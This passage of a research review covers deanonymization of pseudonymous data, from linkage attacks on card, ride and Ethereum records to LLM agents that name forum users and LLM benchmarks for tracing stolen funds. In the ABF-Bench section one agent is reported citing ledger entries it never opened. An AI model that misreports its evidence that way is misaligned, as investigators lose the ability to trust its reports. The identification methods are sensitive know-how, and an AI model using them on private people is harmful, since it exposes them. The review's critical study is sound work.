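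The newer attack requires less access to the network, which may matter more than its better score. In the earlier method, the attacker had to read traffic between nodes as it passed, as an internet provider can. Bitcoin's main software now encrypts that traffic by default. Zhang and colleagues avoid the encryption by connecting directly to the target, which does not require access to a provider's network.

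The method works for only some users, though. Most people use light wallets, which send payments through a node that may belong to someone else, so a correct result can lead to that node's operator instead of the payer. The attacker also has to choose a target and be connected when the payment is made. Unlike the ledger, network traffic can't be searched years later unless someone recorded it at the time.

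## Matching records to outside facts without any learning

The methods described so far link pseudonymous records to each other or to a service. To identify a private person, an investigator usually needs a fact from outside the data, such as where someone shopped on a certain day. Filtering and counting can be enough to find the record that fits such facts.

### Narrowing down the candidates

De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, give the example of someone searching for Scott in a file of card purchases without names. The searcher knows that Scott went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September, and lists the customers who paid at each place on the day Scott was there. If Scott is in the file and only one customer is on both lists, that customer is Scott, and the searcher can read all his other purchases.

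Researchers call this a linkage attack. Each known fact $i$ has a set $S_i$ of records that fit it, and the remaining candidates are the records that belong to every set:

$$S=S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_n$$

The number of records in $S$, written $k$, is the size of the anonymity set.

The number of matching records can shrink very quickly. For *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), researchers looked for themselves in a published file of trips made with Myki travel cards. The time of one trip by a researcher named Ben matched 48 cards, and adding the time of a second trip left only his own. Both trips were at busy commuter hours.

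Smirnov, Schmid and Victor (2026), in *Pseudonymity at Risk*, applied the method to Ethereum. They measured the value of a fact by its information gain,

$$IG=\log_2\frac{N}{k},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates before the fact is known and $k$ the number afterwards. As in the Railgun study, each bit halves the number of candidates. By the end of 2024, 216,376,711 personal accounts had been active on Ethereum, so singling out one of them takes $\log_2 216{,}376{,}711$, or 27.69 bits. A fact that fits 1,000 accounts provides 17.72 bits and leaves 9.97 to find.

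The table shows the average gain from several kinds of off-chain cue. The last column converts each average back into a number of accounts.

| Known fact about a transaction | Average gain in bits | Accounts left at that gain |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 5.79 | 3.9 million |
| Common token (over 100,000 users) | 8.36 | 660,000 |
| Day | 9.82 | 240,000 |
| Hour | 13.91 | 14,000 |
| Rare token (5,000 to 10,000 users) | 14.93 | 6,900 |
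| Exact amount | 24.66 | 8 |

The exact amount alone was enough to single out an account in 70 percent of cases. How much an amount narrows the search varies widely. Thousands of people may have sent exactly 1 ether, but perhaps only one has sent 1.50237.

People sometimes hide the middle of an address in a screenshot but leave the ends visible. Smirnov and colleagues found that the first four and last four characters matched only one account 99.8 percent of the time. The rate is probably lower across all of Ethereum, because they tested a 1 percent sample. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations, so among 216 million accounts, roughly one in twenty should share its combination with another by chance.

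### When the gains from two facts add up

Suppose a ledger has a million accounts, of which 10,000 were active on a certain day and 20,000 have used a certain token. Knowing that a person's account was active that day provides 6.64 bits of identifying information, and knowing that it has used the token provides 5.64. If the two facts are unrelated, 1 percent of the token's users, or 200 accounts, were also active that day. Knowing both facts then provides $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000/200)$, or 12.29 bits, which is the sum of the two apart from rounding.

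But the token's users may be more active than other people. If 2,000 of them were active that day, the two facts together provide only 8.97 bits. The missing 3.32 bits are the overlap, which in general is

$$\log_2\frac{N\,k_{12}}{k_1k_2},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of accounts that fit each fact and $k_{12}$ is the number that fit both.

On Ethereum, the first two characters of an address add almost their full 8 bits to any other fact, because addresses are practically random. Facts about behaviour overlap more. For example, someone who has used USDT, a token tied to the dollar, is more likely to have used its competitor USDC. Dates of activity also overlap heavily. In another test by Smirnov and colleagues, one date on which an account was active provided 9.23 bits on average. Three dates provided 16.84 bits and ten provided 26.64, because people who are active on one day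 tend to be active on others. If the dates were unrelated, three would have provided 27.69 bits, just enough to single out an account.

The study also reports that the day of an account's first transaction provided 11.20 bits and its use of a common token provided 6.32 bits, while the two facts together provided 17.90 bits, 0.38 more than their sum. This surplus probably arose because the researchers paired days and tokens at random. If they had taken the first days from accounts that used the token, common combinations would have come up more often, and the two facts together would have provided no more than their sum on average.

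Gains can also differ widely between people, which an average does not show. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) point out in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* that the popular 33-bit rule of thumb assumes every combination of facts is equally common. Under that rule, 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because $2^{33}$ is about 8.6 billion. In the paper's model, facts that provide 40 bits on average could correctly identify anywhere from 45 to 99 percent of the world's population, depending on how unevenly the combinations are spread.

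### Tolerating mistakes: the Netflix ratings

A strict intersection fails if a single fact is wrong. If Scott really went to the bakery on 22 September, the search discards his record and may leave a stranger's as the only match. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, reduced this problem by scoring records instead of eliminating them. The review *Anonymization* traces the general approach to work by Fellegi and Sunter in 1969.

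Narayanan and Shmatikov used about 100 million dated film ratings that Netflix had published for a competition in 2006. The ratings came from 480,189 subscribers, whose names the company had removed. Given a few films that a person had rated, the program searched for that person's record in three steps:

1. It gave each record points for every known film it contained, with more points if the rating and date were close to the known ones.
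2. It multiplied the points for each film by $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings therefore counted two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.
3. It added up the points and compared the two best records. It accepted the best one only if its lead was more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, and otherwise declared that there was no match.

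The researchers chose a few settings by trial but did not train a model. Given eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates that could be off by two weeks, the program singled out 99 percent of records. Given two ratings with dates accurate to three days, it singled out 68 percent. Without dates, it singled out 84 percent of subscribers from eight ratings of less popular films, two of which could be wrong.

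Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so a target might not be in the file. To test for false matches, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and searched again. The program then usually reported no match. The BERT4ETH test on Ethereum accounts had no such check.

The researchers then tried the program on a few dozen people who had rated films publicly on IMDb. It found two matches, with leads of 28 and 15 standard deviations. The lead was no more than 2 for nearly everyone else. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but leads of that size are unlikely to be accidental. The sample was too small to show what share of IMDb users the method could identify.

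### Four card purchases

De Montjoye and colleagues measured how many purchases it takes to single out a card customer. Their data covered three months of payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops in an unnamed OECD country, and included the shop, day and price of each payment. They picked some of a customer's payments at random and checked whether anyone else had paid at the same shops on the same days.

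Knowing the shop and day of four payments was enough to single out 90 percent of customers. Knowing the approximate prices as well increased the share by 22 percent on average across the numbers of payments tested. Making the data less precise gave only limited protection. When the researchers replaced each shop with a group of 350 nearby shops, each day with a 15-day period and each price with a broad range, four payments singled out fewer than 15 percent of customers, but ten payments still singled out more than 80 percent.

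The paper describes these customers as "reidentified", but nobody had linked any of them to a name. Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues made this objection in a letter in *A new privacy debate* (2015). They added that the study had not shown how often an attacker could obtain the necessary facts. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer agree in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018) that an attacker needs a source with names to identify the person behind a record, even if that record is unique in the whole population.

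Critics also argued that a customer who is unique among 1.1 million may not be unique in the country. *On re-identification not really unique in the shopping mall*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, illustrates this with a simulated population of 22 million. Fewer than 1 percent of these people had a unique set of four purchases, yet 90 percent appeared unique in a 5 percent sample. Everyone else in the simulation shared their set with exactly one other person. That person had only about a one in twenty chance of also being in the sample, so most people in it looked unique.

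Exact doubles are an extreme assumption. If the rest of the country shopped like the people in the sample, but independently of them, at least $0.9^{20}$, or 12 percent, of people would be unique on four purchases. More purchases would raise that share.

In their reply in *A new privacy debate*, de Montjoye and Pentland said that an attacker may know that the target is a customer of the bank. The target must then be among the 1.1 million, and the 90 percent figure applies. They suggested that the outside facts could come from receipts, public check-ins at restaurants or a shop's loyalty programme. A colleague or a large retailer could realistically get these facts, but a stranger would have more trouble finding four exact purchases.

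Sánchez and colleagues also argued that the bank could have protected its customers better with k-anonymity, which replaces details with ranges until every record looks the same as at least $k-1$ others. A match would then be right at most one time in $k$. They demonstrated this on synthetic hospital records. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on “Unique in the shopping mall”*, replied that such records do not resemble modern data sets with many details per person, and that the method fails on those data sets. Only whoever controls the data can apply k-anonymity, so nobody can apply it to the payments on a public ledger.

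### How much learning might add

No published test seems to compare a learned matcher with simple matching on card or bank records, although a thorough search might find one. The closest evidence is in *Expanding the attack surface* (Tournier and de Montjoye, 2022), which used online grocery orders from Instacart. The paper's model turns a customer's orders into a profile of typical purchases and learns how much weight to give each part of the profile. It then compares the profile with orders from a different period.

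The model picked the right customer out of 85,000 in 65 percent of cases. The attacker knows none of the orders in the file, so matching exact purchases wouldn't work. The model therefore lets an attacker use facts that simple linkage can't. A hand-written method for comparing shopping habits might also have worked, but the study reports no test of one on groceries. It does report such a test for phone locations, where the model identified 79 percent of half a million people, 13.6 percentage points more than the best of six earlier methods.

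*Measuring Re-identification Risk* (2023) tested whether someone could match 10 million people across two websites using the topics they browsed. A neural network did best, but only slightly better than a simpler method derived from a mathematical model. Even after eight periods of observation, the chance of a correct match was below 3 percent.

### The Celsius leak

Unlike the card study, court documents released in October 2022 in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency platform Celsius included names. They listed customers with the dates, currencies and exact amounts of their deposits and withdrawals. The blockchain addresses were blacked out, but anyone could search the public ledger for payments that matched these details.

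Smirnov and colleagues simulated this attack without using the leaked names. They collected token payments from Ethereum accounts to 11 known Celsius wallets and treated the day, token and amount of each payment as if they had come from the leak. Then they counted how many depositors' accounts fit those details.

| Known about the deposit | Accounts left on average | Depositors singled out |
|---|---|---|
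| Day | 723 | 0.01% |
| Token | 1,349 | 0.09% |
| Day and token | 52 | 0.60% |
| Exact amount | 1.39 | 74.98% |
| Amount and token | 1.33 | 76.82% |
| Amount and day | 1.14 | 84.83% |
| Amount, day and token | 1.13 | 85.68% |

The amount alone is enough to single out most of the depositors who can be identified this way. Adding the day singles out another 10 percent of depositors, and adding the token then raises the share by less than one percentage point. Anyone with the spreadsheets could run this search with ordinary database queries.

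The real success rate could be lower. The simulated facts came from the ledger, so they were certain to match it, while a leaked record might use another time zone or show an amount after fees. The search also finds only the account that sent the money, which belongs to an exchange if the customer made the deposit directly from one. But a customer with several leaked deposits would give the attacker more facts to combine.

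### Known dates and tokens

An attacker who doesn't know exact amounts needs more facts. In the test of activity dates mentioned above, the researchers used payments from 2024 and left out accounts with more than 250 transactions that year, many of which belong to bots and exchanges. Five known dates matched 84 accounts on average and almost never singled one out. Seven dates singled out an account in 1.7 percent of the combinations tested, and ten dates did so in 59.2 percent. The ten-date result applies only to people who were active on at least ten days, and an attacker would have to learn all ten dates.

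Knowing which tokens an account had sent was about as useful. The researchers considered only tokens with more than 50,000 users. Knowing five of these tokens singled out an account in 25.5 percent of combinations, and knowing ten did so in 52.2 percent. These figures are somewhat noisy. The average number of remaining accounts rises from 11.49 with seven tokens to 12.52 with eight, although another fact about the same account can never add candidates. The researchers must have used different combinations for each number of tokens.

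All these results assume that each person has only one account. If Alice uses one account for savings and another for trading, neither will match a set of facts drawn from both. The search may then find no candidates, or it may single out a stranger who happens to have done all the same things with one account. An attacker could first group Alice's accounts, but the tests on Ethereum showed that this is difficult.

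The tests also assume that every fact is true and exact. For vaguer facts, Smirnov and colleagues propose a score similar to the one used on the Netflix ratings. In their example, someone posts that they started a year ago and added close to 1,000 LINK tokens last week. An account gets 0.4 points for having moved LINK, up to 0.25 for the amount, up to 0.2 for the time and up to 0.15 for its age. An account that is 15 months old and moved 980 LINK five days from the expected date loses half the points for time and scores 0.9. The researchers chose the weights by hand and made up the candidates, so the example doesn't show how often the highest-scoring account would belong to the right person.

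### Clues in social media posts

A language model can help an attacker collect such facts. Smirnov and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of cue types and some worked examples, then asked it to find cues in 10,000 Twitter posts about cryptocurrency from January 2020 to April 2021. Each post mentioned at least one currency by its ticker symbol.

The model found at least one cue in 23.81 percent of the posts, and those posts contained 3.63 cues on average. Almost half of the cues were statements about which currency someone held or had moved. Exact balances and full addresses, which are far more revealing, were much rarer.

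The researchers tested the model on 300 artificial posts, half of which contained cues. It correctly judged whether a cue was present in 99 percent of the posts, and it listed all the types of cue in 86 percent of the posts that had any. Two smaller Gemini models detected cues almost as well but were worse at listing the types.

The model did worse on real posts. On 300 posts labelled by hand, it matched the human labels on whether a cue was present 88.33 percent of the time, but it found every type of cue that people had marked in only 7 of 23 posts. If those 23 were all the posts in which people had found cues, about 8 percent of the 300 contained one, a third of the model's rate for the larger collection. Always answering "no cue" would then have matched the human labels 92 percent of the time.

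Some of the disagreements came from human error. People overlooked a few valid cues that the model found, and they sometimes assumed that an author who praised a currency also owned it. Still, the figure of 23.81 percent depends heavily on what counts as a cue. The researchers also did not remove posts by bots and scammers, so the collection may include descriptions of payments that never happened.

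The figure also doesn't show how many people an attacker could identify. Smirnov and colleagues used the language model only to extract cues and did not try to match any posts to accounts. One person may have written several of the posts, and many of the cues are weak. By the averages above, knowing only that someone has moved a common token would leave about 660,000 possible accounts.

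## Language-model agents on personal text and on transaction data

Simple matching works only once someone has turned what they know into a date, an amount or a film rating. Much of what people reveal online is in ordinary sentences, which a language model can read. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could identify people from their forum posts, but did not try to identify wallet owners. Other researchers have tested language models on the ledger, mostly on tracing stolen money.

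### Naming the person behind an account

The main agent test used Hacker News, a forum about technology and start-ups. Lermen and colleagues picked 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn page in their forum profile, so the researchers knew who they were. Each user went through three steps:

1. A language model summarized the user's posts into a profile covering career, location, interests and similar details.
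2. A model removed the name, usernames, web addresses and anything else that would lead straight to the owner in a web search, such as the name of a software project the user had founded. It kept employers, universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues or local cafés.
3. An agent with web search received what was left and either named a person or gave no answer.

The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for 86. (These counts add up to 337, so one of the 338 users is missing.) Its precision was 90 percent and its recall 67 percent. Running the agent cost $1 to $4 per profile, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

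It did less well on Reddit. It named 13 of 25 academics correctly and 5 incorrectly. In a_second group of 36 people who had asked for résumé advice in a forum for software engineers, it named 9 correctly and 1 incorrectly. The researchers think recall was low in the second group because many of these people discussed general software topics without mentioning an employer or a project.

In one test, the targets had not published their identities. The AI company Anthropic had released interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on the 33 who talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of the names to be right. An earlier attack by Tianshi Li had recovered 6 identities from 24 of the interviews. Neither result could be checked against the true identities, so both counts depend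 on human judgement. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because the papers they describe carry their names.

The agent relied on a commercial search engine, so it is hard to tell how much the language model contributed. The description of the Hacker News test also doesn't mention blocking the users' original forum pages, where their LinkedIn links were presumably still visible. An agent that found such a page would have been able to identify the user from the link. To prevent misuse, the researchers did not publish the agent or its prompts, so others can't easily check either point.

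### Matching profiles in four stages

For larger tests, the researchers dropped the web search and gave a program a fixed list of candidates. The program works in four stages:

1. Extract: a language model turns a person's posts into a short summary of identifying details, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
2. Search: another model converts each summary into an embedding, and the program shortlists the candidates whose embeddings are most similar to the target's.
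3. Reason: a language model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest match. In some tests, a stronger model then compares the two profiles in detail.
4. Calibrate: the program ranks the proposed matches by confidence and discards those below a threshold. A higher threshold gives better precision and lower recall.

In the first test, the program started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for each person's account. In the second, it tried to match what 9,781 Reddit users had written in the main film forum with what they had written in five smaller ones. In the third, it tried to match 5,000 Reddit users' older comments with their newer ones, after the researchers removed a year of comments in between.

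The table gives recall. The Netflix method is the hand-written scoring rule that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on film ratings, adapted to each test.

| Test | Candidates | Netflix method at 99% precision | Four stages at 90% precision | Four stages at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 0.1% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
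| Older and newer Reddit comments | 10,000 | 0.2% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 33.0 percent instead of 45.1 percent for what appears to be the same test, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

The film test was much harder because the program could use only film titles, approximate ratings and dates. Nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90 percent precision, the program matched 3.1 percent of those users, compared with 48.1 percent of users who had mentioned at least ten films in both. The researchers had left out everyone with no film in common, so recall among all users would be lower. This test is probably the most relevant of the three to payments, because a payment history also consists of short facts about one kind of behaviour and contains nothing about someone's job or family.

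The Netflix method worked well on the original ratings, which came with exact scores and dates, but it failed almost completely here, where a language model had to guess both from the tone and timing of comments. In the Hacker News test, the method could use only 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, so it would have missed a rare hobby mentioned in both profiles. A text search that gives more weight to rare words would have been a stronger simple baseline, but the paper doesn't include one. The gain over the Netflix method therefore probably overstates how much language models add to the best simple method.

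The program's own search stage, which compares embeddings without reasoning, is a better baseline. On Hacker News, search alone reached 26.3 percent recall at 90 percent precision, and adding reasoning roughly doubled this to 54.2 percent. At 99 percent precision, reasoning raised recall from 4.4 to 45.1 percent. Embeddings are good at finding similar people, but a confident match requires noticing that two profiles share several unusual details and don't contradict each other.

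### Larger pools and missing people

Recall falls as the number of candidates grows, because more of them resemble the target. At 90 percent precision, recall on Hacker News was 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent with 89,000. The results fit a straight line on which recall falls about nine percentage points with every tenfold increase in candidates. Lermen and colleagues extended this line to estimate recall of 45 percent with a million candidates and 27 percent with 100 million. However, they had no data beyond 89,000 candidates, which is far below the number of accounts on Ethereum.

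Every target in these tests had a match in the pool, as in the search for second Ethereum accounts. In practice, many people on LinkedIn have never used Hacker News, and a good program should give no answer for them.

The researchers examined this problem with the Reddit comments, adding 5,000 targets who had no match in the pool. Precision then depends on four quantities:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+\pi m+(1-\pi)f}$$

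Here $\pi$ is the share of targets who have a match, $R$ is recall, $m$ is the share of targets with a match whom the program pairs with the wrong candidate, and $f$ is the share of targets without a match whom it pairs with any candidate. Precision falls as $\pi$ falls, for the same reason as in the earlier shop example.

Lermen and colleagues report that the program still found at least 9 percent of true matches at 90 percent precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match. Their data can't support this claim. Out of a million such targets, 100 would have a match and the program would find 9, so it could make only one false match in the million to keep its precision at 90 percent.

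The test included only 5,000 targets without a match. A single false match among them would be a rate of 200 per million, so the program must have made none at that threshold. But a program with a true rate of 600 per million would still have about a 5 percent chance of making none in 5,000 attempts. At that rate, only about 9 of 609 answers would be right, a precision of 1.5 percent. The program did rank 9 percent of the true matches above every false match for those 5,000 people. This is good evidence of 90 percent precision if at least about 6 percent of targets have a match, but not if matches are much rarer.

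The researchers ran this test without the final calibration stage, which had greatly improved recall in the ordinary test, so the full program might do better. Showing that it makes only one mistake per million would still require testing it on millions of targets.

### People who weren't hiding

People who link to their LinkedIn page from a forum profile aren't trying to be anonymous. They probably write more freely about their work and home town than people who want to stay hidden, and removing direct identifiers afterwards leaves those details in the text. Lermen and colleagues say that these edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts and that their own recall figures may be too high.

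They argue that the false-positive rate should carry over to real targets, because a well-calibrated program would not guess wrongly more often. Even if this is right, precision would fall. Suppose the agent had faced 338 users who were more careful, named only 23 of them correctly and made the same 25 mistakes. Its precision would have dropped from 90 to 48 percent. The agent might also have given fewer answers when it had less to work with, but the test can't show whether it would have.

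The Reddit tests avoid the problem by splitting one account into two, so they can include people who never revealed their names. But someone who uses one account for everything is likely to repeat themselves in both halves, and people who keep a second account for privacy may keep it free of the subjects they discuss under their own name.

The models may also have read some of these posts during training. The researchers point out that letting the model reason for longer raised recall on Hacker News from 36.0 to 45.1 percent at 99 percent precision. This suggests that memory alone can't explain the results, but it doesn't show how much memory helped. On the other hand, the models that reasoned about matches, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

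Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator would recognize the same signals as a language model, and that the model mainly reduces the effort required. They estimate that the agent does in minutes what could take a person hours, although they didn't time anyone doing the same task. The estimate seems reasonable, since reading hundreds of comments and checking several candidates is slow work.

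Running the agent on 10,000 profiles, at $1 to $4 per profile, would cost an attacker $10,000 to $40,000. If the error rate from the Hacker News test held, the agent would assign the wrong name to about 740 of those profiles.

### Reading a map of payments

The ledger contains no comments for a language model to summarize. *Large Language Models for Cryptocurrency Transaction Analysis* (Lei, Xiang and colleagues, January 2025), a Bitcoin case study, is an early attempt to use language models on it. The researchers had models sort addresses into eight types, such as exchange, gambling site or mining pool, given a few labelled examples and a text description of the payments around each address. They had to trim the larger payment maps to fit the models' input limits.

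GPT-4o chose the right type in 50.49 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for a random guess. It did about as well as conventional tree-based models given the same small number of examples. When the language models received ten calculated features instead of a map, the best of them was right 46.68 percent of the time, which was less accurate than a random forest.

The language models reported most details of a single address or transaction with at least 98.5 percent accuracy. Their accuracy was between 24 and 58 percent when they had to analyse the transaction data, for example to find the address or transaction with the largest incoming amount.

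The models in this study are now about two years old, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The study also tested classification, not attribution.

### Following stolen money

By 2026, researchers were giving language models tools to query the ledger over many steps. They tested these agents on tracing, which means following stolen money from one address to the next. The results of four such studies conflict on whether agents do this better than simpler programs.

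The earliest study, *LOCARD* (Yu and Knottenbelt, April 2026), found no advantage in using an agent. It tested an agent running on GPT-4o on swaps between ledgers, such as paying in bitcoin and receiving ether. Given the payout, the agent had to find the original payment. The researchers gave it a rule, which was to look for payments made shortly before the payout and worth enough to cover it. A plain program following the same rule matched or slightly outperformed the agent for every pair of currencies. Both nearly always included the true payment in their list of candidates, but ranked it first in only 4 to 62 percent of cases. The agent cost about $0.20 per trace. Yu and Knottenbelt present this as evidence that an agent can follow a forensic rule faithfully, and don't claim that it beats a script.

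In *CryptoFlowBench* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent did much better than simple methods at tracing money from 22 thefts and other incidents on Ethereum. Each program was given a starting address and had to follow the money through several payments and stop in the right place. The best agent scored an F1 of 0.734, compared with 0.432 for the best trained classifier and 0.345 for the best fixed rule for dividing up mixed funds. The agent could revise an earlier choice when later payments didn't fit, while one wrong turn could lead the other programs further astray. It could also consult blockchain explorers (websites for looking up ledger entries), so part of its lead may come from extra information.

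This test had only 51 tasks, and the results depended heavily on the language model. The same agent scored 0.202 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which often failed to use the tools properly or to answer in the required format.

In a harder version, where the program also had to find the starting address, the agent scored 0.375 and a random forest 0.309. When the researchers supplied the correct starting address, the random forest's score rose to 0.588, but the agent's fell to 0.306. There were only 22 tasks, and knowing the starting address should not make them harder, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

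*ABF-Bench* (Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt, 2026) compared agents with stronger hand-written programs on the February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, whose proceeds moved back and forth between Ethereum and Bitcoin. A program had to report each movement of the money and the ledger entries that proved it, using a limited number of queries. The hand-written tracers check payments in a fixed order. A breadth-first tracer, for example, checks everything one step from the start before going on to the second step. The table shows averages over 31 tasks.

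| Program | Recall | Precision | Share of allowed queries used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first tracer | 0.88 | 0.78 | 92% |
| Depth-first tracer | 0.77 | 0.78 | 87% |
| Specialized agent (GPT-5.5) | 0.75 | 0.92 | 47% |
| Codex, a general agent (GPT-5.5) | 0.47 | 0.92 | 33% |
| Claude Code, a general agent (Opus 4.8) | 0.10 | 0.87 | 16% |

The specialized agent beat the breadth-first tracer on only 7 of the 31 tasks. It found evidence faster at first but stopped with more than half of its queries unused, so better instructions about when to stop might close some of the gap. Claude Code scored very low because it often cited ledger entries it had never opened, which earned no credit under the scoring rules. Without that rule, its recall would have been 0.54.

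Agents were much better than the tracers at noticing when money had reached a service that holds funds for its customers. When the task did not mark such a service, the specialized agent stopped there in 89 percent of the cases it examined. The tracers never stopped there and went on to follow the service's own payments, which is why their precision was lower. Recognizing these services may be the agents' most useful skill for naming an owner, because police can ask the service for its customer's details. An agent that recognizes a service from its behaviour still has to find out which company it is.

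In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in these tests, on 24 thefts and scams in November. It averaged 81 percent precision and 60 percent recall. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 84.73 percent, counts relevant transfers that appeared in the agent's search results, including those it never reported.

Recall was below 2 percent in the three largest cases. In the Bybit case, the agent reported 2,085 transfers, nearly all of them relevant, but the list contained 199,518. The agent had only 50 rounds of queries, too few to examine most of the branches the money took. Ordinary software can easily check hundreds of thousands of entries, so a simple tracer might have found far more. The main results don't include a simple tracer for comparison, so they can't show how much the language model added.

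Some of the agent's apparent mistakes may also be errors in the answer key, which came from earlier studies that had traced money from known addresses. In one case, the agent saw 193 listed transfers and left them out of its report, but 192 of them had a value of zero.

All four studies include the money stolen from Bybit, so their results are less independent than they look. The theft was in the news before most of the tested models came out. Yu and colleagues removed the names of the exchange and the suspected thieves from their tasks, yet Claude Code's output still mentioned the incident in 21 of 31 runs. A model's training data may include useful details about a famous theft, but it will include nothing comparable about a private person's payments.

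### From a post to a wallet

None of these studies asked an agent to name a wallet's owner, and Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude real-world attribution from their test. Press reports have nevertheless presented the forum results as a threat to wallet owners' anonymity. Protos' *AI agents want to identify your crypto wallet using social media* reports that crypto influencers have treated Lermen and colleagues' paper as a warning that agents can now unmask wallet owners. The article acknowledges that the researchers "didn't focus on crypto wallets specifically", and the paper contains no test on wallets.

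Other details in the article don't match the paper either. Protos describes the method as taking in posts by billions of people, but the largest pool had 89,000 accounts. Protos also says the researchers used Claude tools, but the paper names models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for the four-stage program and none for the web agent. The article gives the cost of less than $4 right after describing the four stages, although that figure is for the web agent.

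The threat to wallets could still be real. Suppose someone writes on a forum under a pseudonym and mentions having sent 1.50237 ether to an exchange last Tuesday. An attacker who wants to connect the wallet with a name has to do three things:

1. Spot the payment among the person's posts. Smirnov and colleagues tested a language model on this, and it missed many of the clues in real posts.
2. Find the matching account on the ledger. The same researchers measured how often exact facts single out an account, but only with facts taken from the ledger itself.
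3. Identify the author of the posts. Lermen and colleagues measured this, mainly for people who had made their identities public.

An attacker could also begin with a known person, use the four-stage program to find that person's pseudonymous accounts, and then search the accounts' posts for mentions of payments. In either case, multiplying the published success rates would be misleading, because they come from different groups of people. The users easiest to identify from their posts may never mention a payment, and those who do mention one may have several wallets.

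Starting from a wallet without any posts would be harder still. The four-stage program works because both profiles describe the person in similar terms. Both may describe a nurse who keeps snakes, for example. A payment history contains amounts, times and trading partners, and very few of these match anything on a LinkedIn page.

Researchers could test whether an agent can get from a person's posts to their wallet by studying people who openly list a wallet address in their profile. They would delete the address, give the agent the posts and ask it to find the wallet. They should include people with no wallet on that ledger, to measure how often the agent wrongly picks someone else's. They should also run an ordinary database search on the dates and amounts in the same posts, since it might find most of the same wallets. These people would be no better hidden than the Hacker News users, so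 the test would probably overstate how often an agent can find a wallet that its owner keeps secret.

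## AI tracing products in use and what is known of their performance

Tracing companies began selling language-model agents to police, banks and exchanges in March 2026, while researchers were still publishing the first tests of such agents on stolen funds. The commercial agents have an advantage over most of the researchers' agents because they can look up the names the companies have attached to addresses over many years. It is hard to tell how much they improve on the companies' older software, since almost all the evidence comes from the sellers.

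### What the products do

Chainalysis announced its AI agents on March 31. They work inside its existing platform and, according to CoinGeek, draw on billions of screened transactions and more than ten million past investigations. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Launches AI Agents for Crypto Crime Investigations* adds that the agents could write reports on demand, sort the alerts that monitoring software raises about suspicious payments, and resolve some of those alerts without a person making the decision.

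Accounts differ on how the agents use Chainalysis's data. Traders Union's *Chainalysis launches AI agents to expand blockchain analytics capabilities* describes them as trained on it, whereas CoinGeek describes them only as informed by it. A model trained on past investigations might have learned how experts trace money, but one that only looks up labels would just speed up what customers could already do in Reactor.

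In November, Chainalysis introduced Chain, a workspace where agents can search all of the company's data. It is still in limited preview. Torpey (2026), in *AI Cops Are Now Tracking Crypto Transactions Through the Dystopian Blockchain Panopticon*, reports that Chain can draw a graph of an investigation, write it up, and turn an investigator's tracing method into an automated workflow. Customers can also connect Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Chainalysis claims to have mapped more than 450 billion transactions and identified over 180,000 entities. Ethereum alone has had more than 200 million active personal accounts, so the database can identify only a small fraction of private owners.

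TRM Labs launched Co-Case Agent on March 25 as a free addition to its tracing software. According to TRM Labs (2026), the agent follows funds, checks an investigator's graph for mistakes and suggests the next step. The investigator decides whether to act on its suggestions. The agent logs every interaction and doesn't change the graph without the investigator's knowledge.

TRM Labs launched Ardence on October 13 for government investigators, cyber analysts and compliance teams. It goes beyond ledger data by combining information from more than 60 partners, including company records, identity data, sanctions lists and material from the dark web. An investigator can start with a wallet, a username or a phone number. According to TRM Labs, Ardence then runs the series of searches that analysts used to run by hand and returns an "attributed cluster", with a record of where each piece of information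 came from.

Of these products, Ardence seems the most likely to help name a private person, because it can connect a wallet with identity data, but the example on its product page is a fictional investigation of a company's suppliers. TRM Labs' *All-source investigations*, a guide to this kind of work, stresses checking each finding against the others before drawing a conclusion.

TRM Labs' *AI's Role in Blockchain Intelligence* distinguishes machine learning, which groups addresses by clues such as shared spending, timing and common trading partners, from generative AI, which summarizes networks and drafts reports. The company says that tracing tools have used machine learning from the start. Generative AI is newer, and a person must check its output against the ledger before using it in a formal case. A customer who buys an agent may therefore be paying mainly for an easier way to use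 clusters and labels that already existed.

Torpey mentions two more competitors. Elliptic released an agent called Decode in September, and Crystal Intelligence previewed an AI investigator the day before Chain appeared.

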